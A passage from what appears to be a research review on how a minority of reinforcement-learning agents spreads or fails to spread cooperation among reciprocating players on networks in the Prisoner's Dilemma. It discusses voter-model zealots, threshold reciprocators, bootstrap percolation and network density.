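The network's structure can't change where a lone learner eventually leads the copiers, but it greatly affects how long this takes. A good measure of this time is the average length of a trail, which is the number of rounds between the learner's move and a typical copier playing it.

| Position of the one learner | 100 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 1 | 1 |
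| Complete network | 99 | 9,999 |
| Square lattice | 168 | about 31,000 |
| Outer agent of a star | 198 | about 20,000 |
| Ring | 1,683 | about 16.7 million |

On the complete network of 100 agents, copiers that start at a cooperation level of 0.5 would reach about 0.81 after 99 rounds with a steadily cooperating learner. On a ring of 10,000 agents, reaching that level would take far more than two million rounds.

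These figures follow the rule that Mobilia (2012) gives for how long a single zealot's opinion takes to spread through N agents. This time grows as N² in one dimension, N ln N in two, and N in three or more.

Adding learners greatly shortens the average trail if they are far apart. On a lattice of 10,000, 25 evenly spaced learners would cut it from 31,000 rounds with one learner to about 840. The same 25 in a five-by-five block would cut it only to about 15,000, because trails would have to reach one area instead of any of 25 separate places.

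When evenly spaced learners make up 5% of the players, the average trail on the lattice is about 23 rounds long. Sheng and colleagues' learners needed about 10,000 rounds to form clear preferences, so nearly all the delay comes from learning. With only one or two learners, copying takes longer than learning. Sheng and colleagues also report longer delays when Q-learning is very rare, but in the version where every agent switches at random between Q-learning and tit-for-tat.

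On an infinite lattice, even the final outcome depends on the number of dimensions. *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* studies a zealot that copies its neighbours like everyone else but also switches spontaneously to its favoured opinion at some rate. In one and two dimensions, the zealot eventually wins over every agent, and the strength of its bias makes little difference in the long run. A learner's exploration is somewhat more harmful than the zealot's changes of opinion, because it introduces new defections, whereas the zealot adopts the other opinion only from a neighbour.

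The gap between a voter's average opinion and unanimity shrinks as 1/√t in one dimension, but only as 1/ln t in two. If we drop the constants from Mobilia's formula for two dimensions, the average opinion of a copier ten places from the zealot would rise from 0.5 to 0.75 after about 10⁴ rounds, to 0.875 after 10⁸ and to 0.95 after 10²⁰. On a finite lattice, it would reach these values much sooner because trails can't keep moving away forever.

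On an infinite three-dimensional lattice, a random walk may never reach the zealot, and the zealot's influence falls off in proportion to 1/distance. In one of Mobilia's examples, the zealot holds its favoured opinion about two-thirds of the time, and an agent roughly three places away holds it only 51.7% of the time. Even a zealot that always held the opinion would raise that figure only to about 55%.

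### Which agents should be learners?

A trail moves to a random neighbour at every step, so it visits agents with many neighbours more often. On a randomly wired network, it ends at a given learner roughly in proportion to that learner's degree, so a learner with fifty neighbours has about twenty-five times the weight of a learner with two. Suppose a scale-free network has five learners. Four of them cooperate and have two neighbours each, and the fifth defects and has fifty. The copiers' cooperation would settle at about 8/58, or 0.14, compared with an average of 0.8 among the learners.

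Masuda (2014), in *Opinion control in complex networks*, studies where a party should apply its influence when an opposing party is doing the same. The zealots in this model are outside the network, and each is linked to one or more voters. On a large star, two opposing zealots linked to different outer voters share the voters equally. If one of the zealots is linked to the centre instead, it wins two-thirds of them.

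Hubs were also good targets in a 200-agent scale-free network, but the number of neighbours wasn't all that mattered. In one case, an agent with 22 neighbours was a slightly better target than the largest hub, which had 34. In a network of 379 scientists linked by joint papers, targeting any of several agents, including some with few neighbours, won a larger share than targeting the largest hub. Real networks often consist of loosely connected groups, and a hub in one group may have little influence on the others.

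Hubs can also be poor targets when time is short. Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, find that on networks with very unequal degrees, an influencer should target agents with few neighbours if the horizon is short and hubs if it is long. In *Transmission errors and influence maximization in the voter model*, they find that hubs are better targets when copying errors are rare, and agents with few neighbours are better when errors are common.

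This exception probably doesn't apply to learners. An outside influence takes time to change a hub's behaviour because the hub also responds to all its other neighbours. A learner placed at the hub doesn't have to be persuaded, and its neighbours can copy it in the next round. How many do so depends on how many other links they have, so the best position for a learner is a hub whose neighbours have few other links.

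A hub gives a harmful agent the same advantage as a helpful one. *On the role of zealots in a best-of-n problem* (2024) studies voters choosing between two options of different quality. Zealots at the hubs of a scale-free network could lead the population to the worse option if degrees were unequal enough. On a network with more even degrees, the population still agreed on the better one. Tit-for-tat players copy moves with no bias toward the better one, so a defecting learner at a hub would spread its behavior even more easily.

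### Copiers that make mistakes

All of this assumes that copiers never err. Suppose instead that a copier moves at random with probability μ in each round and copies otherwise. (Moving at random 1% of the time is the same as reversing 0.5% of moves.) A trail can now end at a random move before it reaches a learner, and such a move is cooperative half the time. If w is the probability that the trail reaches a learner first, and the learners cooperate at a rate c, the copiers' cooperation level is

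wc + (1 − w)/2.

On a complete network of N agents with ℓ learners,

w = (1 − μ)ℓ / [(1 − μ)ℓ + μ(N − 1)].

With five learners among a hundred agents and an error rate of μ = 0.01, w is 0.83. If the learners cooperate 99.5% of the time, the copiers cooperate 91% of the time. The table gives the copiers' cooperation level for other numbers of learners and error rates.

| Learners among 100 agents | No errors | μ = 0.001 | μ = 0.01 | μ = 0.05 |
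|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The learners' effect depends roughly on how their share of the population compares with the error rate. Five percent learners can easily outweigh 1% errors, but they outweigh 5% errors only about half the time. With errors, the number of learners also has to grow with the population. A single learner among 10,000 agents with 1% errors would raise the copiers' cooperation from 0.5 to about 0.505, whereas without errors it would eventually bring them all to 0.995.

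Errors also make the final level of cooperation depend on the network, because longer trails are more likely to end at a random move. On a large lattice with 1% errors, a lone learner's influence fades over a distance of about five agents. Each of its moves leads to about 46 later moves on average, regardless of the lattice's size. If 5% of the agents were evenly spaced learners, the copiers' cooperation level would be about 0.90, slightly below the 0.91 on the complete network.

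With symmetric errors, five learners on the complete network bring the copiers' cooperation to 0.91. If every error produced a defection, they would bring it to only 0.83. Symmetric errors also limit the harm from bad learners. Five learners that almost always defect would reduce the copiers' cooperation to 0.09 with symmetric errors, compared with 0.005 if every error produced a defection.

### A lattice with copiers alone

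One of Sheng and colleagues' results conflicts with the voter model. On any finite lattice without learners or errors, chance should eventually leave the copiers all cooperating or all defecting. Mobilia and colleagues (2007) give the time this takes in two dimensions as proportional to N ln N. For 10,000 agents, an estimate that includes the constant is roughly 20,000 rounds. Yet Sheng and colleagues' map of their all-copier lattice after two million rounds still shows large blocks of cooperators and defectors, with a cooperation level of 0.51.

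An average over many runs could still be near one half, but a single map can't show both outcomes.

Synchronous updating is another possible explanation. If the lattice is coloured like a chessboard, every agent on a white square copies an agent on a black square, and vice versa. Since all agents move at once and the lattice has an even number of rows and columns, it contains two separate populations that never influence each other. Each becomes unanimous. In about half of all runs, they should settle on opposite moves, so that the white squares cooperate while the black ones defect, and they swap every round. The cooperation level then stays at exactly 0.5. But a map of this state would show a fine chessboard pattern, without any large blocks.

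Large blocks would persist if the copiers occasionally moved at random, but in the published procedure only the learners do. Sheng and colleagues also report that a very small number of learners can bring the whole lattice close to full cooperation, which couldn't happen if copiers moved at random as often as learners do. Perhaps the copiers made random moves much less often, or the map comes from an earlier round. Rerunning the lattice without learners and recording the cooperation level separately for each run and each colour of square could distinguish between these possibilities.

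## Does the effect survive when the reciprocators follow another rule?

A few learners can bring a whole population of copying tit-for-tat players close to full cooperation, because a copier plays one neighbour's move against everyone it meets and so spreads it through the network. Per-neighbour tit-for-tat players, which answer each neighbour separately, and threshold reciprocators, which cooperate only if enough of their neighbours did, don't pass moves on in this way, and a small minority of learners achieves much less with them.

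### Per-neighbour tit-for-tat

In *Emergence of cooperation in a population with bimodal response behaviors*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) mixed per-neighbour tit-for-tat players with imitators, rather than reinforcement learners, on a square lattice. An imitator compares its payoff with a neighbour's and usually copies that neighbour if the neighbour earned more.

The lattice held about a million agents. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a payoff of 1, defecting against a cooperator gave a temptation payoff T between 1 and 2, and everything else gave 0, so an exploited cooperator lost nothing. Each agent chose its first move toward each neighbour by coin toss. Agents then updated one at a time. A tit-for-tat player answered each neighbour with the move that neighbour had made toward it. An imitator copied another agent's overall rate of cooperation. For example, after copying a neighbour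 that cooperated on three of its four links, it cooperated on each of its own links with probability 3/4.

With imitators alone, cooperation survived only if the temptation to defect, T, was below about 1.04. With tit-for-tat players alone, it stayed near 0.5 whatever the value of T. Mixtures did better than either. At T = 1.2, the best mixture had about 52% tit-for-tat players and a cooperation level of about 0.86.

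That is also the level Sheng and colleagues found with equal numbers of Q-learners and copying tit-for-tat players. From there, adding more copying tit-for-tat players raises cooperation toward 1, while adding more per-neighbour players lowers it toward 0.5. In their review, Zheng and colleagues list both studies only as mixtures with tit-for-tat, so a reader could easily miss that the name covers two rules.

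Cooperation falls because each link between two per-neighbour players is a separate game that no other agent can influence. If the two players' moves differ, whichever player updates first copies the other, and neither move changes again. When the starting moves are coin tosses, half of these links end in permanent cooperation and half in permanent defection.

Now suppose a share ω of the agents play tit-for-tat, scattered at random, and all the others cooperate fully. A share ω² of the links joins two tit-for-tat players, and half of those links are deadlocked in defection. Every other link has at least one steady cooperator, and a tit-for-tat player on the other end answers with cooperation. The cooperation level is therefore about

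1 − ω²/2.

Ma and colleagues found that the formula 1 − ω²/2 for the cooperation level fits their simulations very well once ω, the share of tit-for-tat players, is above its best value. At ω = 0.9, the formula gives 1 − 0.81/2, or about 0.60. With copying tit-for-tat players and Q-learners, the cooperation level at the same share is nearly 1.

Below the best share of tit-for-tat players, imitators hold cooperation back because they form sizeable clusters in which they copy defectors who earn more. Tit-for-tat players counter this. Some happen to start with mostly cooperative links, so they earn more than the rest, and nearby imitators copy their willingness to cooperate. At T = 1.2, nearly all the imitators cooperate when the share of tit-for-tat players is above 52%.

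### The same ceiling for learners

The formula doesn't depend on how the other agents came to cooperate, so its limit also applies to learners. Applying it to learners is a new calculation, since Ma and colleagues had none in their model. A learner can change how its neighbours play against it, but not how two reciprocators play against each other, because reciprocators respond on each link only to moves made on that link.

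A ten-by-ten lattice with five learners and ninety-five per-neighbour tit-for-tat players has 200 links. If no two learners are adjacent, the learners touch 20 links. Each of the other 180 joins two reciprocators, and 90 of those end up in mutual defection. Even if the learners always cooperate, the cooperation level can't exceed 110/200, or 0.55. The reciprocators then make 200 cooperative moves out of 380 per round, so their own level rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

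| Share of tit-for-tat players | Highest possible level, everyone | Highest possible level, tit-for-tat players only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Learners would probably get close to these limits. They have more reason to cooperate than among copiers, because at r = 0.1 a single per-neighbour reciprocator is enough to make cooperation more rewarding than defection. Per-neighbour tit-for-tat is therefore the version that best teaches learners to cooperate, but it spreads cooperation the least.

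The deadlock also protects the population from bad learners. If everyone starts by cooperating and five learners then defect forever, they end cooperation only on their own 20 links, so the cooperation level falls from 1 to 0.9. Among copiers, the same five learners would eventually reduce cooperation across the whole population to almost zero.

Errors don't raise the limit on cooperation. When errors are as likely to turn cooperation into defection as the reverse, average cooperation between reciprocators moves to one half from any starting point, including full cooperation, and the learners can't prevent this. With five learners, the population's cooperation rate settles at about 0.55. With copiers that move at random 1% of the time, it would settle at about 0.9.

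Whether players move simultaneously or in turn makes some difference. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports that when players take turns, a single mistake on a cooperative link leads to mutual defection until somebody makes another mistake.

A little forgiveness would increase cooperation here far more than a few learners would. If every reciprocator cooperated after one defection in ten and nobody made errors, each deadlocked link would get repeated chances to escape defection, and once both players cooperated they would never stop. All 200 links would therefore end in cooperation, even with no learners.

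### Other networks, and who sits at the hubs

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment on random and scale-free networks of about a million agents with four neighbours on average. On both, adding tit-for-tat players first raised cooperation and then lowered it, and a larger temptation generally meant less cooperation. As one might expect, scale-free networks had no special advantage, because the imitators compared average payoffs per link, so a hub gained nothing from having many links.

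They also worked out the best share for a well-mixed population:

best share = √2(T − 1) / [√2(T − 1) + 1].

This share is 0.22 at T = 1.2 and 0.59 at T = 2. The derivation is partly empirical because it relies on simulations showing that cooperating and defecting imitators earn the same until the best share is reached. Its predictions matched simulations with 512 agents. At T = 1.2, a well-mixed population therefore needs fewer than half as many tit-for-tat players as the lattice to make every imitator cooperate. It can reach a cooperation level of about 0.98 because fewer of its links join two tit-for-tat players.

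Placement mattered more than the type of network. The best share of tit-for-tat players was smaller when they were the agents with the most neighbours and larger when they were those with the fewest. This shift was stronger on scale-free networks, where the number of neighbours varies most. Ma and colleagues explain it by the number of links between tit-for-tat players and imitators, which is where cooperation grows. A few tit-for-tat players with many neighbours provide as many of these links as a larger group with few neighbours.

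The reverse applies to a learning minority, because reciprocators are already plentiful and the aim is to have as few links between them as possible. On a large scale-free network like the one Ma and colleagues used, the best-connected 5% of agents hold about 26% of all link ends. If those agents are the learners, about 55% of links join two reciprocators (ignoring any tendency of hubs to link to one another), and the ceiling is about 0.73. The ceiling falls to 0.55 if learners are placed at random, and to about 0.52 if they have only two neighbours each.

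If coin tosses decide the opening moves, full cooperation requires a learner on at least one end of every link, except links that happen to start with both agents cooperating. On a star, one learner at the centre is enough. On a square lattice, half the agents must be learners, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, and on a complete network all but one must be. Among copiers, a single learner anywhere on any of these networks would eventually bring about full cooperation.

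### When agents switch between the rules

Ma and colleagues also tried probabilistic mixing, where each agent chooses at every update whether to play tit-for-tat or imitate. This removed the ceiling on cooperation. When agents played tit-for-tat 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, they all came to cooperate at every temptation from 1 to 2. The same happened when they almost always played tit-for-tat, but it took much longer.

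In this version, no link joins two permanent tit-for-tat players. If agents play tit-for-tat in 90% of their updates and imitate in the rest, the chance that neither agent on a given link has imitated in twenty rounds is about 2%. An agent in a deadlock can therefore soon copy a more cooperative neighbour, and its partner on the deadlocked link will then cooperate in return.

Ma and colleagues found that most of the rise in cooperation came from imitation updates, while tit-for-tat updates changed the level much less. But imitation only helped when agents played tit-for-tat often enough. When they played it just 10% of the time, cooperation fell.

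The results were similar on random and scale-free networks. But they don't show what a minority can do, because every agent in the population imitates from time to time and can therefore leave a deadlock. Such a population differs a lot from one in which ninety-five agents never can.

### Reciprocators with a threshold

A threshold reciprocator plays the same move against all its neighbours, as a copier does, but it chooses that move by counting cooperators instead of copying one neighbour. Zhao and colleagues mixed such agents with Q-learners on a 100-by-100 lattice at r = 0.1. The table shows the results for each threshold under structural mixing. The second column gives the calculated probability that a reciprocator cooperates in the second round if all first moves are coin tosses.

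| Cooperating neighbours required | Chance of cooperating in round two | Reciprocators alone | As reciprocators replace learners, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | All cooperate | rises |
| 1 | 0.94 | All cooperate | rises |
| 2 | 0.69 | All cooperate | rises |
| 3 | 0.31 | All defect | rises until about 30% reciprocators, then falls |
| 4 | 0.06 | All defect | falls |

At thresholds 0 to 2, as with copying tit-for-tat, cooperation is highest when reciprocators are in the large majority. But the few remaining learners don't cause it here, because these reciprocators reach full cooperation from a coin-toss start by themselves. At thresholds 0 and 1, those learners cooperate less than they would in a population made up only of learners. Replacing the last learners with reciprocators makes the population more cooperative.

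At threshold 3, learners increase cooperation only when they are the majority. At threshold 4, adding even a few reciprocators lowers cooperation, and adding more eventually eliminates it.

At threshold 3, no mixture cooperates above about r = 0.18. This limit appears to come from the learners, since a population of learners alone also stops cooperating there.

A small minority of learners doesn't rescue cooperation in any of these five cases. When the threshold is 2 or lower, the reciprocators reach cooperation from a random start without any learners, and a few learners aren't enough when it is 3 or higher.

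### Why a few learners can't convert strict reciprocators

The answer depends partly on timing. Strict reciprocators stop cooperating thousands of rounds before a learner could discover that cooperation raises its payoff, so the learner has to revive cooperation among agents who all defect. If neighbours' moves were independent, a cooperation level of p among threshold-3 agents would become p³(4 − 3p) in the next round, so a level of 0.5 would fall to 0.31, then 0.09, then 0.003.

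This situation closely resembles bootstrap percolation, a process studied in physics. Some sites on a lattice start active, and an inactive site becomes active once at least k of its neighbours are active. Active sites stay active. The two processes are identical if the initially active sites are learners that always cooperate and all the reciprocators start by defecting, because the number of cooperators around a reciprocator then never falls, so a reciprocator that starts cooperating never switches back.

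On an infinite square lattice, the outcome depends on whether k is above 2. *Recent advances in percolation theory and its applications* (2015) cites a proof by Schonmann that with k = 2, any share of active sites, however small, eventually activates the whole lattice. With k = 3, no share below 100% is enough.

If four reciprocators in a two-by-two block all defect, each has two defectors among its four neighbours, so at most two of its neighbours can cooperate. With a threshold of 3, all four therefore defect forever, even if everybody around the block cooperates. If 5% of agents are learners placed at random, about 81% of two-by-two blocks contain no learner.

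*Threshold-Controlled Geometric Reorganization in 2D Bootstrap Percolation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed the process over time on finite lattices. With k = 2, activity spread over long distances. With k = 3, the spread stopped because the sites that were ready to switch soon ran out, although plenty of boundary remained between active and inactive areas. With k = 4, nearly all the switching happened in one step.

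If only a small minority of the agents, say 5%, are learners who always cooperate, about one threshold-3 reciprocator in two thousand has the three learner neighbours it needs to switch. That share rises to 31% when half the agents are learners, 48% when 60% are, and about 65% when 70% are. This is probably why the best mixture contains so many learners.

Even at threshold 2, five learners on a ten-by-ten lattice can convert at most twenty of the ninety-five reciprocators if the reciprocators start by defecting. A reciprocator that switches already has at least two cooperating neighbours, so its switch can't lengthen the boundary of the cooperating area. Five separate learners have a total boundary of twenty sides, which encloses at most a five-by-five square containing the learners and twenty reciprocators. The learners can reach this limit by standing in a diagonal line, for example. A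 single steady cooperator converts everyone only at threshold 1.

The infinite-lattice result for k = 2 is misleading for a lattice of this size. Holroyd (2002) proved in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation* that on a very large lattice with L sites on a side, the share of initially active sites needed to activate the whole lattice is about 0.55/ln L. This share falls so slowly that halving it requires squaring L.

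This theorem also applies to defection among threshold-3 reciprocators, which defect as soon as two of their neighbours do but cooperate only when at least three cooperate. On a large enough lattice, a small share of learners that always defect would therefore spread defection through a population of these reciprocators that started in full cooperation, and the same share of learners that always cooperate could never restore cooperation.

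### When a learner's own move matters

On a lattice, a copying neighbour copies a learner's move with probability 1/4, whatever the other players do. A threshold neighbour is affected by the learner's move only if its other three neighbours leave it exactly one cooperator short of its threshold. The table gives the probability of this, assuming that each of those three cooperates independently at the population's average rate.

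| Reciprocator's rule | Others cooperate 50% of the time | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 1 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Threshold 2 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Threshold 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Threshold 4 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| Copying tit-for-tat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, counting only the next round, a learner surrounded by four reciprocators does better by cooperating only if this probability is above 0.10. Among mild reciprocators who nearly all cooperate, the probability is far lower, because each of the learner's neighbours has three other cooperating neighbours and doesn't react to what the learner does. The learner therefore does best by defecting.

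Zhao and colleagues' results fit this well. At threshold 2, learners cooperated more as the share of reciprocators grew, up to about 40%. Beyond that, reciprocators almost always cooperated whatever the learners did, and the learners cooperated less. At threshold 3, learners cooperated often while reciprocators were few, but stopped cooperating as reciprocators became too numerous to win over.

At threshold 4 the incentive is strong only in a population that already cooperates, and that cooperation is easily disrupted. Every reciprocator next to a defector defects in the next round, so one exploratory defection by a learner spreads outward and never dies out.

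The learners' preferences differ surprisingly little between success and failure. Zhao and colleagues compared threshold-3 populations with 30% and 70% reciprocators. In both, the average learner preferred to cooperate when at least four of the five agents it counts (itself and its four neighbours) had cooperated, and to defect when two or fewer had. The preference differed only when exactly three had cooperated, changing from cooperation at 30% reciprocators to defection at 70%.

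Most of the difference was in how often learners encountered each situation. With 30% reciprocators, they most often saw three or four cooperators out of five, while with 70% they most often saw none. At 70%, even learners that would maintain cooperation could do little to help, because they almost never encountered any.

### Sudden collapse when agents switch rules

Letting agents alternate between Q-learning and either version of tit-for-tat made cooperation almost complete under a wide range of conditions. The range is narrower with threshold reciprocators. Zhao and colleagues had each agent follow the threshold rule with a fixed probability in each round and its Q-table otherwise.

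At threshold 3, a modest amount of the threshold rule helped cooperation more than any lower threshold did. At a probability of about 0.33, however, the cooperation level dropped suddenly from 0.75 to 0.25, and at about 0.41 it dropped to zero. At threshold 4, cooperation collapsed in a single sudden drop at about 0.13.

Close to the first drop, runs with the same settings could end at either the high or the low level. Maps of the lattice show that when agents used the threshold rule 30% of the time, cooperation first declined and then took hold by chance in a few clusters. Inside these clusters the threshold was met, so agents following either rule kept cooperating, and the clusters grew until they covered the lattice. At 40%, clusters of defectors formed instead, with only small groups of cooperators among them. At 50%, no cooperating clusters formed.

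The drops occurred in the same places on lattices from 100 to 300 agents on a side, so the collapse isn't caused by a small population. There are two drops up to about r = 0.12, one between 0.12 and 0.18, and none above that, because there is no cooperation to begin with.

At thresholds 0 to 2, switching between rules gave more cooperation than fixed roles when agents used the threshold rule less than about 85% of the time. Above that, it gave slightly less, because those around them cooperated so reliably that agents acting on their Q-tables found defection profitable.

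Zhao and colleagues also let agents switch rules whenever their payoff fell, as Sheng and colleagues had done with tit-for-tat. Cooperation became high but unsteady at thresholds 0 to 2, and disappeared at thresholds 3 and 4. At any time, between 50% and 60% of agents were using the threshold rule, well above the share at which cooperation collapses under probabilistic mixing.

### Softer thresholds, and people

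A strict cut-off is a rather artificial rule, so Zhao and colleagues tried a gradual one. With n cooperating neighbours and a threshold of ξ, the reciprocator cooperates with probability

1 / (1 + exp[(ξ − n)/K]),

where K sets how gradual the change is. At K = 0.5 and a threshold of 3, this gives 0.12 for two cooperating neighbours, 0.50 for three and 0.88 for four.

When reciprocators followed a gradual rule instead of the strict one, the benefit of adding a few of them disappeared under structural mixing at threshold 3. Zhao and colleagues explain that learners have less reason to cooperate if a reciprocator may still defect after its threshold is met. Under probabilistic mixing, cooperation collapsed suddenly at threshold 2, which it had not done under the strict rule.

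Copying tit-for-tat is also gradual, but it has no bias at any level of cooperation, so even a small push from learners adds up over many rounds. A threshold rule pulls the population toward one extreme or the other, and a small push must overcome that pull to have a lasting effect.

People don't follow any of these rules exactly. In the experiments that *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) analyses, a few participants nearly always cooperated, others nearly always defected, and most were "moody conditional cooperators". According to *Social imitation vs strategic choice, or consensus vs cooperation* (2014), after cooperating, such players become more likely to cooperate again in almost direct proportion to the number of neighbours who cooperated. After defecting, they are unlikely to cooperate whatever their neighbours did.

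So people resemble copiers only while they are cooperating. A rough calculation suggests that this greatly weakens the agents' effect. Suppose a person who has just cooperated does so again with a probability equal to the share of neighbours who cooperated, and a person who has just defected returns to cooperation 20% of the time, whatever the neighbours did. If everyone meets everyone, cooperation settles at 0.20 from any start short of full cooperation. Replacing 5% of the population with agents that always cooperate raises the level among the rest to only about 0.21, because the agents have no influence on anyone who has just defected.

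## Which networks help learners themselves to cooperate?

A minority of learners can spread cooperation only to the extent that they cooperate themselves. Most of the evidence so far concerns learners surrounded by reciprocators. On the lattice, learners with no tit-for-tat neighbour preferred to defect in every state, so a group of learners placed side by side may spread little cooperation.

If five of a hundred agents are learners and they are placed at random, only about 4% of the average learner's neighbours are also learners, whatever the network. Links between learners therefore matter mainly when learners are numerous or placed close together. Having many neighbours can also make learning harder or easier, even for a lone learner. Nearly all studies of this question use populations in which every agent learns.

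### Dense networks and short paths

Son and colleagues gave each of 32 agents its own neural network and placed them on 300 graphs: 100 random, 100 small-world and 100 scale-free. In each encounter, an agent played one randomly chosen neighbour. Before moving, it saw only that opponent's last move, which the opponent may have made against another agent. The benefit of cooperating was five times the cost, the discount factor was 0.99, and the agents explored 5% of the time. After 100,000 rounds, Son and colleagues measured the share of encounters in which both players defected.

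Denser graphs had more mutual defection. On random graphs, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once the probability of a link was above 0.2, or about six neighbours per agent. On scale-free graphs, mutual defection rose as the number of links made by each agent added to the graph increased from one (about two neighbours per agent) to four (about seven).

Mutual defection was also more common on networks with a short average path length. A path's length is the smallest number of links connecting two agents.

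| Graph | Short paths | Long paths |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Below 2.5: mutual defection above 0.8, with one exception | No threshold given |
| Scale-free | Below 2.5: above 0.8 in many runs | Above 3: never more than 0.6 |
| Small-world | Below 3: reaches more than 0.9 | Above 3.5: stays below 0.6 |

Players may not have cooperated much even on the better graphs. If two players moved independently and mutual defection occurred in 60% of rounds, each would cooperate only about 23% of the time.

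On random and scale-free graphs, adding links also shortens paths, so it's hard to tell whether the number of links or the path length matters. The small-world graphs help separate the two because agents always have four links on average and only the amount of rewiring varies. Son and colleagues argue that defection reaches everyone sooner when paths are short. That explains why defection spreads faster on short-path graphs, but it might become just as common on long-path graphs in a longer run. Rewiring also breaks up triangles of mutual neighbours and makes the number of links per agent less equal, so path length may not be the cause.

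Son and colleagues argue that a high degree affects an agent much as a lower discount factor would, because an agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same kind of opponent several times in a row. With their rescaled payoffs, always cooperating against a steady tit-for-tat player is worth 20, alternating 0.15 and always defecting −19.5. The three are equal if the discount factor falls to 0.2.

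A rough calculation gives the number of retaliators a learner needs among its neighbours, where a retaliator is an agent that has learned to copy its opponent's last move. Cooperating benefits a learner only if its next opponent is a retaliator, so the share of retaliators among its neighbours must be above c/(γb), which is 0.202 here. A learner with up to four neighbours therefore needs one retaliator, and a learner with five to nine needs two.

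If 10% of agents are retaliators placed at random, cooperating is the better choice for 19% of agents with two neighbours, 34% of those with four and 11% of those with six. On a complete network it is the better choice for nobody, because retaliators make up the same 10% of everyone's neighbours. On a sparse network, some learners have an unusually high share of retaliators among their neighbours, and cooperation can start there.

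The limit of four neighbours comes from the same condition, b/c > k/γ, that applied to learners among copiers when only the next round counted. The limit fits the graphs fairly well, since mutual defection took over at around five or six neighbours. But Son and colleagues never varied the benefit-to-cost ratio, so the match could be a coincidence. Repeating the experiment with a ratio of 10 would test whether the condition holds.

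### A peak at three or four neighbours

Ku and colleagues placed 2,500 Q-learners on a square lattice and varied the number of neighbours each had from one to twelve, choosing them at random from the nearest sites first. Each agent makes the same move against all its neighbours and sees how many of them cooperated last round. At r = 0.1, cooperation was highest with three neighbours and lower with fewer or more.

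With one neighbour, agents defected persistently and cooperated only through exploration. With three, they cooperated for about six rounds at a time and defected for about fifteen. With twelve, they cooperated for only one round at a time, but they switched moves in 14% of rounds, far more often than exploration could explain. Even at the best neighbourhood sizes, the average learner preferred to defect in every state, and the cooperation came from a minority of agents with different preferences.

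Ku and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between having enough information and being able to learn from it. An agent with k neighbours has k + 1 states in its table, and it rarely visits some of them if k is large. The effect of the learning rate supports this explanation. A higher rate reduced cooperation in small neighbourhoods, where agents had plenty of experience and gained little from learning faster, but raised it in large neighbourhoods, where agents had little experience of each state.

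If only incentives mattered, cooperation would peak at a different neighbourhood size. At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, one fully responsive neighbour is enough to make cooperation worthwhile for an agent with up to nine neighbours. Cooperation was also negligible at every neighbourhood size when γ was 0.7 or less, although a learner facing a tit-for-tat player would need a γ of only 0.09 to cooperate. Two learners playing each other are a more relevant comparison, and they would need a γ of about 0.59 according to the formula of Ding and colleagues.

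One-way links may be another cause of the low cooperation with one or two neighbours. Each agent draws its own neighbours, and the published procedure doesn't specify whether the links go both ways. If they don't, an agent may be watching a neighbour that isn't watching it, and reciprocity can't develop between them. The chance that a neighbour is watching the agent in return is only 25% with one neighbour, 50% with two, 75% with three and 100% with four.

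One-way links can't fully explain this, though, because cooperation also peaked on scale-free networks, where links are mutual. The most cooperative agents on those networks had four neighbours.

Whether learners cooperate probably also depends on what they can see. Ku and colleagues leave the agent's own last move out of the state, so their learners can't play win-stay, lose-shift, the rule that best sustains cooperation between two learners. They can learn tit-for-tat, but it isn't stable among learners, as Geng and colleagues also found.

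Ku and colleagues also built a simplified model that leaves out agents' positions and uses the preferences measured in the simulations. It reproduced the overall rise and fall of cooperation, which suggests that clusters of cooperators aren't needed to explain the pattern. But it doesn't explain the preferences themselves, and its predictions were less accurate at two to four neighbours, where neighbouring agents' moves were strongly correlated.

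### Why hubs defect

On the scale-free networks, agents with few neighbours cooperated fairly often, while hubs hardly cooperated. The reverse happens in imitation models, because neighbours copy a cooperating hub that earns a lot. Ku and colleagues' learners don't copy anyone, and their payoffs are averages per neighbour, so a hub doesn't earn more just by having more neighbours.

The result also differs from the earlier calculation that a lone learner at a hub among copiers has the strongest reason to cooperate, because here the hub's neighbours can be learners too. Copiers with no other links always repeat the hub's last move, but a learner may have come to prefer defection in every state, and then the hub can't influence it.

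At r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, counting only the next round, a hub gains by cooperating if more than about 10% of its neighbours respond. A hub with fifty neighbours needs six that respond, while an agent with four neighbours needs only one. If few learners are responsive, some agents with four neighbours will have a responsive one by chance, but the share of responsive agents around a hub will usually be close to the share in the whole population. Hubs can therefore have a weaker incentive to cooperate, and their larger tables also make learning harder.

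How hard a large table is to learn also depends on the neighbours. A Q-learner at the centre of a star with fifty copiers has a table of fifty-one rows, but the copiers all cooperate after it cooperates and all defect after it defects. It encounters only two of the fifty-one states, so it has little to learn. A hub surrounded by fifty independent learners encounters a different mix of cooperation and defection almost every round.

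So hubs may still be good positions for a learning minority if their neighbours are reciprocators with few other links. An ordinary scale-free network lies between these extremes, because a hub's neighbours also copy other agents and the number of cooperators varies more. One could test this on the network of Ku and colleagues by keeping Q-learners only at the hubs and replacing all other agents with copiers. At r = 0.1, the hubs should then learn to cooperate, though perhaps slowly.

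### Learners who watch only their own payoffs

Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, used a much simpler learner that doesn't see other players' moves. This Bush–Mosteller learner treats a payoff as satisfying if it is above a fixed aspiration level. A hundred of these learners are arranged on a ring, each with the same number of neighbours on either side. Depending on the version, they keep their places or are reshuffled after each round.

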